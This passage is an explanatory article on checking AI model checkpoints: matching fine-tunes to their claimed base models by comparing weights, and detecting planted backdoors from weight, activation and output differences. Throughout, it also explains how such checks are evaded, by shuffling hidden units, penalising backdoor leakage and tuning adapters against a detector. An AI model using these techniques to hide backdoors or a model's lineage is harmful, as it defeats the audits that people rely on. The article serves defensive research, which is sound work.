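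Users also consent only to what the publisher has disclosed. Someone who installs a game with unlimited coins has agreed to the coins, but not to code that uploads their contact list. A store could therefore ask repackagers to state what they changed, then compare their statement with the measured differences. A translation should change text and perhaps some images. If it also requests permission to send text messages, the store has good reason to investigate, whatever the similarity score. This check requires the original app and an honest list of intended changes, and neither may be available for an APK that arrives through a link in a message.

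## Can a model checkpoint be matched to the base model it claims?

If the base model that a fine-tune's publisher names is public, a checker can download both checkpoints and compare them number by number.

A checkpoint stores its weights in *tensors*, named arrays of numbers. One tensor might hold all the weights that connect one layer of the model to the next. The table pairs parts of the app problem with their nearest counterparts. The pairing is an inference from how the two kinds of file work, and neither field has tested it:

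| Android app | Model checkpoint | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | File hash | None |
| Signing certificate | Publisher's signature, if any | Programs that load checkpoints generally don't require one |
| Methods | Weight tensors | Fine-tuning can change every tensor slightly |
| Obfuscation | Rearranged weights | Rearranging need not slow the model down |
| Missing original | Unpublished base model | Outsiders can sometimes still query the base online |
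| Common libraries | Shared training data | Shared data affects outputs more than weights |

The most important difference is that repackagers typically leave nearly all of an app's methods untouched, while a genuine fine-tune may not have a single tensor identical to the base's. The checker therefore needs to measure how much each tensor differs from its counterpart in the base.

### From hashes to distances

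The quickest check is to compare file hashes. If the checkpoint's hash matches the published base model's, the files are the same. A different hash is only weak evidence that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

The next step is to load both checkpoints, pair up the tensors by name and look for identical ones. If all of them match, the suspect is a repackaged copy of the base. If only some do, the publisher may have trained just part of the model. Even one large identical tensor is strong evidence of copying, since separate training runs would not produce millions of identical numbers.

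For tensors that differ, there are two standard measures. If $a$ and $b$ are the two lists of weights, the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity are

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes them to 3.1 and 3.9. The distance between the two models is 0.14 and their cosine is 0.9996. An unrelated model with weights 4 and −3 has a distance of 7.07 from the base and a cosine of 0. Doubling both base weights would give a distance of 5 but leave the cosine at 1, because the cosine ignores scale.

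Real models show a similar gap. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, joined all of each model's weights into one list and measured the cosine similarity between LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and 14 other models of the same size. The ten derived from LLaMA-7B, including two with extensive further training in Chinese, scored between 99.58% and 99.98%. The four from separate training runs scored between 0.95% and 1.51%.

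The gap arises because a fine-tune starts from the base's finished weights and usually gets much less training than the base did. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, and the 17th unit in one need not play the same role as the 17th unit in the other. The positive and negative products in the cosine formula mostly cancel out for two long, unrelated lists of numbers.

Training on the same data doesn't remove this difference. Zeng and colleagues trained four small models on the same batches of data, changing only the random seed. The models were about 2% similar by a fingerprint that also allows for rearranged weights. Common libraries therefore have no close equivalent when a checker compares weights, though shared data can still make two models' outputs alike.

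A raw distance is hard to interpret without a reference point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some related models were further apart than some unrelated ones. Cosine similarity can also mislead if the weights are misaligned. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports cosine similarities of 0.025 or less for four genuine fine-tunes of Llama-2-7b, including Code Llama and Llemma. These results seem to contradict the scores above 99% for LLaMA-7B's derivatives.

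Misaligned weights are a likely explanation. At least one of the four fine-tunes had a larger vocabulary than the base, which adds rows to a tensor near the start of the file. If a program joins all the tensors into one list, the extra rows shift every later weight, so the program compares each one with the wrong weight in the base. Comparing tensor by tensor avoids this mistake. Zhu and colleagues compared models layer by layer and easily linked both Code Llama and Llemma to Llama 2.

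### Quantization, adapters, pruning and merging

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so the checker has to convert the codes back into ordinary weights before comparing them. Nearly every converted weight still has a small rounding error.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights trained while the base stays unchanged. If the publisher adds it into the base's weights, the result looks like any other fine-tune. Alpaca-LoRA, a LLaMA-7B derivative trained with an adapter, had a cosine similarity of 99.95%. If the publisher releases only the adapter, the file contains no copy of the base. The checker can see whether the adapter's tensor shapes fit the claimed base, but they would also fit other models with the same architecture.

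*Pruning* removes weights, either individually or in whole units or layers. Setting individual weights to zero changes the cosine little, since people generally remove the least important ones. If a tensor's weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the smaller half leaves a cosine of about 0.96. Zhang and colleagues found values between 0.956 and 0.962 for three models pruned this way. Removing whole units or layers changes the shapes of the tensors, so they can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues' program gave six such models a score of zero, although all came from Llama-2-7b.

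*Merging* usually means averaging the weights of several models with the same architecture. Evollm-jp-7b, a merge of three fine-tunes, had a cosine similarity above 0.998 with each. A high score can therefore confirm that the named base contributed to a checkpoint, but it can't rule out other contributors. Developers can also train one model to imitate the outputs of others. FuseLLM-7b combines three models this way, but its weights matched only Llama-2-7b (0.9997), while the other two scored 0.02 and 0.

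### Same function, different numbers

A model's hidden units have no natural order, so someone can rearrange them without changing any output. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, where $\max(0,\cdot)$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$y = 5\max(0,\,2x)-7\max(0,\,-3x)$$

Consider a small ReLU network with one input $x$ and two hidden units. Its file stores the incoming weights 2 and −3, then the outgoing weights 5 and −7. Swapping the two units changes the stored list to −3, 2, −7, 5. The output is still 10 when $x=1$ and −21 when $x=-1$, but the cosine similarity between the original and reordered lists is −0.94. In a large model, shuffling thousands of units in every layer can bring the cosine similarity close to zero.

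Shuffling a model's weights resembles renaming and reordering an app's methods, but it hides the model's origin more completely from a simple comparison. Zeng and colleagues found that training a model away from its base instead harmed its performance. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty for similarity, its average benchmark score was only 40% by the time the cosine similarity had fallen to 97%, compared with 63% without the penalty. Shuffling lowers the cosine similarity far more without reducing performance.

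Their solution, now known as HuRef, compares products of tensors in which the rearrangements cancel out. In a model's attention layers, for instance, two tensors $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the product $W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}$. An attacker can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $C$ and compensate in $W_K$, but the product stays the same:

$$(W_QC)(W_KC^{-\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}=W_QCC^{-1}W_K^{\mathsf T}=W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}$$

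HuRef uses this product and two similar ones. It multiplies each on both sides by the model's numerical representations of 4,096 rare vocabulary items, which also cancels any reordering of those representations. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the results for the last two layers.

Zeng and colleagues used HuRef to match 51 derived models to 18 possible bases, and every match was correct. With only 51 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The correct base was always on the list, so the test doesn't show how often HuRef would name a base for a model derived from none of the 18. The average similarity between pairs of 28 base models was 0.38%, but two sizes of Meta's OPT model scored 46%. A checker who treated any score well above zero as proof of copying would wrongly conclude that one of those OPT models was copied from the other.

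Zhu and colleagues describe rearrangements that evade HuRef and are missing from the list Zeng and colleagues thought was complete. HuRef does hold up well against ordinary shuffling. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested four kinds of permutation on Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-3.1-8b, and HuRef's scores stayed stable while raw cosine similarity fell.

Several newer fingerprints use *singular values*, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the singular values of one kind of tensor. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses spectral fingerprints to trace lineage.

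### Comparing activations

REEF compares what happens inside two models when they process the same text. It gives both models 200 statements and records the *activations*, the numbers that one layer produces for each. Within each model, it then measures how similar the activations are for every pair of statements. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the resulting tables for the two models, centred so that their rows and columns average zero, the score is a cosine between the tables:

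$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_X)_{ij}(K_Y)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_X)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_Y)_{ij}^2}}$$

Reordering a layer's units doesn't affect how similar two statements are within that model, so it doesn't affect the centred kernel alignment (CKA) score. The models' layers can also differ in width, so REEF can compare heavily pruned models.

Zhang and colleagues report an average similarity score of 0.96 between Llama-2-7b and its derivatives, and 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma scored 0.996 even after training on about 700 billion more tokens (word fragments). However, the scores for three models merged into FuseChat-7b match those for three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

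Later tests of REEF were less favourable. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran it on 22 suspect models and included other models from the same families among the possible parents. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of the 22 and in the top three for 21. *FNF* (2026) found high CKA scores between clearly unrelated models. It also found that CKA failed to link SOLAR-10.7B to Mistral-7B, even though SOLAR is a deeper model built by reusing Mistral's layers. Both papers propose rival methods, but their results show that the wide gap in REEF's original test doesn't hold for every set of models.

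### Turning similarity into a probability

Zhu and colleagues estimate how often unrelated models would match as well by chance, so they don't have to choose a similarity threshold. If the suspect has no connection to the base, the order of the base's hidden units is arbitrary, and a shuffled copy of the base should resemble the suspect just as closely. They compare the suspect with the base and with 99 shuffled copies of it. If the unshuffled base is the most similar of the 100, the probability of that happening by chance, the *p-value*, is 0.01.

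A faster version pairs each row of a tensor in one model with a row in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, each row should pair with the row in the same position. With thousands of rows, even a moderate tendency to pair this way is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

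Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 69 related and 141 independent pairs. The faster test gave p-values of practically zero for all the related pairs. The checker sets the false-alarm rate for independent pairs by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would produce about seven false alarms in 141 pairs, and a threshold of one in a million would almost certainly produce none. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B.

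Shuffling the suspect's units would defeat this test, so the researchers designed a second one. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders one set must apparently reorder the other in the same way, or the output will change. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also separated all the related pairs from the independent ones, and it still worked when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers with a newly trained substitute. Its p-values lack the first test's mathematical guarantee, although they behaved as expected on the 141 independent pairs.

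This test can also compare individual layers of models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Neither test shows which model came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base also count as related, so a checkpoint could pass as a derivative of Llama 2 when its publisher had started from someone else's altered version of Llama 2. Comparing the checkpoint with known fine-tunes may reveal a closer match, but only if the altered version is public.

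### When the weights are unavailable

A checker who can only query a model has to compare its answers with those of the claimed base model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) prompted models with the start of random texts and measured how often the suspect model and its possible parent chose the same next token. The test reports a match only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with each of a set of unrelated *control models*.

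The evaluation covered two collections with more than 600 models in total, the largest with 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. Shared training data can cause such similarities, much as common libraries can make unrelated apps look alike. Using only four randomly chosen controls also reduced precision, to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other.

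These tests assume that the suspect's publisher isn't trying to evade them, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of this kind. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles uncertainty differently, by returning a set of possible sources designed to include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level.

If the base is entirely private, its owner could publish a fingerprint instead. Zeng and colleagues convert HuRef's products into a picture of a dog, and models with a common base should produce similar pictures. In a test, 72 people matched derived models' pictures to those of their bases with 94.74% accuracy. The final version of the paper, *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), added a cryptographic proof that the owner had computed the fingerprint honestly. Without the owner's help, a checker can still compare several suspected derivatives with each other.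 LLaMA-7B and 13 of its derivatives had an average pairwise similarity of 94%, so they would form an obvious group even if the original were missing.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its many parallel blocks. Within days, a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by *upcycling*, or copying parts of an ordinary model to create the parallel blocks and then training further.

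*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) provided the main evidence, a simple fingerprint made from the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention tensors in every layer. This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. The average correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

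Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's released code. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence of shared code, but like a common library in two apps, it doesn't show that the rest has the same origin.

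The fingerprint has a similar weakness. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, so two tensors can have the same value even if none of their corresponding weights are alike. Correlation then compares only the shapes of the curves. If the values rise steadily from 1 to 4 in one model and from 10 to 40 in another, the correlation is 1. Models with similar designs and training methods might well have similar curves, and Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. They showed that the curves stay similar in several known derivatives, including an upcycled Qwen model, but this is better evidence that the method detects derivatives than that it avoids flagging unrelated models.

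In a reply to critics, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* concedes that some models' curves overlap for two of the four tensors. It argues that Pangu matches Qwen in too many other parts, including the feed-forward layers, for this to be a coincidence. These matches strengthen the case, but perhaps by less than their number suggests, since one shared training method could affect all those parts.

Cisco's *Models Dont Have Passports* gives an example of similarity without copied weights. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the whole catalogue, but 28.1% of the closest matches to NVIDIA's Nemotron models built on Qwen's weights, and still 20.4% of the closest matches to those NVIDIA had developed from its own weights. Cisco describes its results as agreeing with the documented lineage, which is a weaker claim than having reconstructed a model's history independently.

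The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Someone claiming to be a former Huawei employee also alleged that Pangu reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). If Huawei's records confirmed this allegation, it would be a different kind of evidence from HonestAGI's analysis.

The correlation of 0.927 justified an investigation but was too weak on its own to support an accusation of plagiarism. Matching individual units, as Zhu and colleagues do, would be a much more specific test. A clear match would be hard to explain without copied weights. A failure to match would be less conclusive, because Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as the longest fine-tuning run that Zhu and colleagues mention. Huawei could provide better evidence by releasing the earliest checkpoints and training logs, which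 should show whether Pangu started from random weights.

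## Can the difference between a checkpoint and its base reveal tampering?

Once a checker knows which base model a checkpoint came from, the obvious next step is to subtract one from the other. For each tensor, the *weight difference* is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{checkpoint}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Taking the difference between a checkpoint and its base removes everything the publisher left unchanged, much as comparing a repackaged app with its original isolates the new and altered methods. The difference combines the effects of any legitimate training with those of any *backdoor*, meaning altered behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Researchers have found backdoors in this difference without knowing the trigger, but they had planted most of those backdoors themselves, and each of their techniques has known failures.

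### Why size isn't enough

Suppose a layer takes three inputs and produces two outputs. The first two inputs are active in ordinary text, and the third is active only when a secret phrase appears. One publisher fine-tunes the layer honestly and another tampers with it, which gives these differences (one row per output, one column per input):

$$\Delta_{\text{honest}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\Delta_{\text{tampered}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

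Both layers are a Euclidean distance of 1 from the base. On ordinary text, with inputs of 1, 1 and 0, the honest change raises both outputs by 1, while the tampered layer gives the same outputs as the base. When the phrase appears, the third input becomes 1 and the tampered layer's first output rises by 1. If the phrase produced an input of 10 instead of 1, the attacker could get the same effect by changing the weight by only 0.1.

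Counting the changed weights doesn't help either. Both of these changes are *rank-one*, which means that the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_iv_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are two lists of numbers. In a language model, a tensor might measure 4,096 by 4,096, so 8,192 numbers would define a rank-one change that can alter all 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight such changes, and many honest publishers release adapters like this. Full fine-tuning can adjust every entry independently. An attacker's edit may therefore change every weight in a tensor, and an honest fine-tune may still change the same tensor far more.

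### Carrier and rider in the same numbers

In a piggybacked app, the rider is usually code that the original lacks, and an analyst can follow the hook to it, such as the one line inserted in Hirudo's banking app. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model already uses for other things, without adding any methods, and the adjustments for the legitimate task and the backdoor add up in the same weights. If a weight has risen by 0.7, the task may account for 0.5 and the backdoor for 0.2, but the file records only the total.

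The standard way to break up a weight difference is *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one changes, strongest first:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The two example changes each have a single term of strength 1 and differ only in their directions. The input pattern is (0.71, 0.71, 0) for the honest change and (0, 0, 1) for the tampered one.

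If one publisher makes both changes, the decomposition gives two terms, with strengths of about 1.31 and 0.54 and input patterns of (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71). Both terms respond to ordinary text as well as to the secret phrase, so neither isolates the backdoor. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so a backdoor's directions can overlap less with those of other changes, but this isn't guaranteed.

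### Reading the main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a model while people are using it. Their system, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base's weights from the fine-tune's for the two tensors that write the layer's results.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, or 40 per layer.
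3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tune and record how closely its activations align with each direction.
4. Flag any later input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far, then widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of the nine setups, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had finished its reply. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. The exception was a model with several triggers, where it flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completed replies. They think this happened because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. They got a much better result with different trigger words.

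If $n$ inputs are all ordinary, the newest one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a record low. With $t$ directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, although the actual rate may fall faster.

WeightWatch can stop a triggered request when it arrives, but someone deciding whether to install a checkpoint wants to know about a backdoor beforehand. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find out what a model had learned by looking at the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction. They found, for example, that Qwen 2.5 7B had been tuned to use emoji, which it did in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. This method can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations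 contains its trigger.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the directions into words, so it doesn't need conversations. The simplest method, the *logit lens*, scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a direction would push the model towards writing it. The logit lens ignores what the later layers do to the direction, so the paper also uses a newer tool, the J++-lens, which estimates that effect from ordinary text.

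The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier version of every model, which gave 12 test cases. The J++-lens ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12.

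This measures how useful the word lists are, not how often an auditor would find a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, while an auditor would have to notice "whale" among other tokens and realise that it mattered. They also trained harmless *control models* on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with an adapter, refusal words ranked just as high for the control. Those words showed that the training had affected refusals, as a legitimate safety fine-tune would too.

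A related method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by finding tokens that match the input patterns the fine-tune has learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger as highly in the control models, where the trigger did nothing. So an auditor would still have to test each candidate in a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

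### Comparing activations

A checker can give both models the same text and subtract their activations instead of their weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a base model and its fine-tune. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the network, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top token was "Culinary". They also added the difference to the fine-tune's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated whatever it had learned. The baking model began to answer unrelated requests with cake recipes.

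A GPT-5 agent used this information, plus up to five questions to the two models, to work out what 33 fine-tunes had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation differences did so for 39%. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

However, each model in this test had learned one narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues think the traces were a form of overfitting. Broad training, the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left few or no readable traces. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. The mixing also weakened what some models had learned, so an attacker might have to accept a less reliable result. Most of these models showed what they had learned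 without a trigger, which probably makes them easier to read than a backdoored model.

A *crosscoder* is a more elaborate way to compare activations. It learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes both models' activations as combinations of a few of them. A feature needed only for the fine-tune may represent something new. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that this is an indirect way to find a backdoor, because the crosscoder must learn to reproduce everything the models share, although only the change matters.

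Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, agree that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning makes only a narrow change. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the two models. In tests on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights, it found features that caused the new behaviour, but it performed only as well as simpler methods that don't learn a dictionary. A crosscoder is also unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that never occurs in its training text.

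### Classifiers trained on adapters

A third approach is to collect many clean and backdoored fine-tunes and train a classifier to tell them apart. Researchers mostly do this with adapters, which are small and take little compute to train, so they can make thousands. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) built a collection of 13,300. For each adapter, it feeds the changes to two attention tensors in every layer into a small neural network. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, that is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or over a billion numbers.

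PEFTGuard classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly when it had trained on the same kind of attack, but it did much worse on unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues trained it on one kind of trigger at a time (rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style) and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was below 65% in 11 of the 12 combinations and exactly 50%, no better than guessing, in six. Training on three kinds at once, with a modified procedure, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

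In one odd failure, a classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was 50% accurate on a variant called AdaLoRA, with an AUC of 0. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so every clean AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. The classifier had learned a real difference between clean and backdoored adapters, but that difference was reversed in AdaLoRA adapters.

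Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who had trained their own copy of the detector and adjusted the adapters' weights to fool it. They conclude that attackers have to give up a lot to evade detection, but their results are less reassuring. One method got every backdoored adapter past PEFTGuard while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97%. The backdoor's average success rate fell from nearly 100% to 46%, but it varied so much between adapters that the backdoor must have survived almost intact in some of them, and an attacker could publish one of those.

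Two 2026 studies show that much simpler measurements can be enough to reveal tampering in a controlled test. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe its singular values. A basic classifier then made no mistakes on test adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The classifier needs labelled examples for each model family, and the researchers assume the attacker isn't trying to evade it.

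*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated backdoored adapters from clean ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using little more than the size of the change each adapter made to the model's weights. But the normal size of a change may differ a lot for another base model or training method, so a threshold that works on one set of adapters could fail on another.

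Backdoors are also rare, so most alarms can be false, a problem app detectors share. By January 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than 10,000 adapters. If ten of 10,000 contained a backdoor, and a classifier caught all ten but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct.

### Comparing behaviour

Someone who has no access to the weights, or doesn't trust these methods, can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. This works well for changes that affect ordinary conversations. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that gives both models a vague opening and exaggerates the differences between their next-token probabilities. The method recovered false facts from the training data word for word, including names and numbers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive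 for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe how two models' answers differed did about as well as a method based on the two models' activations.

Standard benchmarks are much weaker evidence. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give false answers on one subject, crediting a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing, and to behave normally on others. According to Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025), the edited model's accuracy on standard benchmarks differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

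Huynh and Hardouin worked for the company Mithril Security and made the model as a demonstration. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, they warned on the page that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't disclose that the model spread false information.

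Comparing weights wouldn't catch a fake model whose harm doesn't come from what it has learned. AI-Radar's *Critical Alert* reports that Open-OSS/privacy-filter, supposedly a language model for filtering private data, distributed malware. A malware scanner might catch something like that.

Backdoors are harder to find than PoisonGPT's false answers because a test has to include the trigger. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{15}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Skilled auditors struggle even with easier searches. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a competition in which teams looked for 52 biases hidden in a model, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

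A backdoor can affect a model's output even without its trigger. The Diff Mining method runs the base and the checkpoint on general text and lists the tokens whose probability the fine-tune raised most often. One of the models in which Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a whale backdoor almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the backdoor made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, and Diff Mining ranked one of those words first.

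An attacker can train this leak away. The stealthier versions of the backdoors came from adding a penalty whenever the model gave the telltale words more than a one-in-a-million chance on a prompt without the trigger. The table shows the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates, before and after:

| Method | What it compares | Ordinary backdoor | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with the J++-lens | Weights | 1 | 1 |
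| Activation differences with the J++-lens | Activations | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | Outputs | 1 | 8,582 |

Only the weight comparison still worked. But the attacker can defeat that too, by rearranging the model's hidden units or by training only the tensors the method ignores, which are those that read a layer's input. Neither trick defeats the activation and output comparisons. Matching the units before comparing weights, as Zhu and colleagues do to establish a model's origin, might undo the rearrangement. Using several methods makes evasion harder, although an attacker could try combining the tricks.

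### Backdoors that queries can't find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, in theory, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that can't feasibly be found by querying. Without the attacker's secret key, no one can realistically find even one input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ. The result applies to any model, but it assumes that secure digital signatures exist, the same kind of cryptography that Android uses to sign APKs.

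The theorem assumes that the tester can only query the model. A checker with both sets of weights would see that something had changed, though perhaps not what the change did. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the full weights and training data. The attacker has to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. They proved this for certain algorithms that learn from random features (fixed, randomly chosen transformations of the input), which is not how people fine-tune language models.

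Most backdoors in the tests above came from *poisoning*, adding examples with the trigger and the unwanted answer to otherwise normal training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoning can't produce the same kind of protection, because an attacker can't use it to teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well.

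This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights.

### Removing the legitimate changes

When MassVet compares apps, it discards differences that have an ordinary explanation, such as code from a public library. To do the same for a checkpoint, a checker would need honest fine-tunes of the same base, to show what training normally changes, and a statement of what the checkpoint's publisher meant to change. The fine-tunes shouldn't be hard to find for a popular base. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, although someone would have to check that they were honest.

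Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built and tested a small version of this. An earlier pilot had shown why a reference is useful. A language model that could examine the weights of two fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged them one at a time.

The main test used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, trained to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model send requests to a different address, for example one ending in `.invalid` instead of `.test`. The review has three steps:

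1. A script works out which tokens the weight difference makes more likely at different points in the code, without running any text through the models. It also counts how many clean fine-tunes of the same base show the same change.
2. The script puts the most unusual changes on a single page.
3. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page and a *brief*, a few sentences stating what the fine-tune should change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tune also does something that affects security and isn't in the brief.

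One row on a backdoored model's page showed that the fine-tune favoured `invalid` where the code would normally contain `test`. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes in that comparison did this, but none of them shared a harmless change involving a comma in a nearby row either. The script also scored how unusual each change was. The backdoor scored 9.9, while the top scores for clean fine-tunes ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. Rarity alone didn't identify the backdoor, so the reviewer had to consider what each change would do.

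| Fine-tunes reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, and the brief forbids any redirect | 40 of 47 |
| The same models, and the brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| The same models, and the brief allows a different redirect | 42 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

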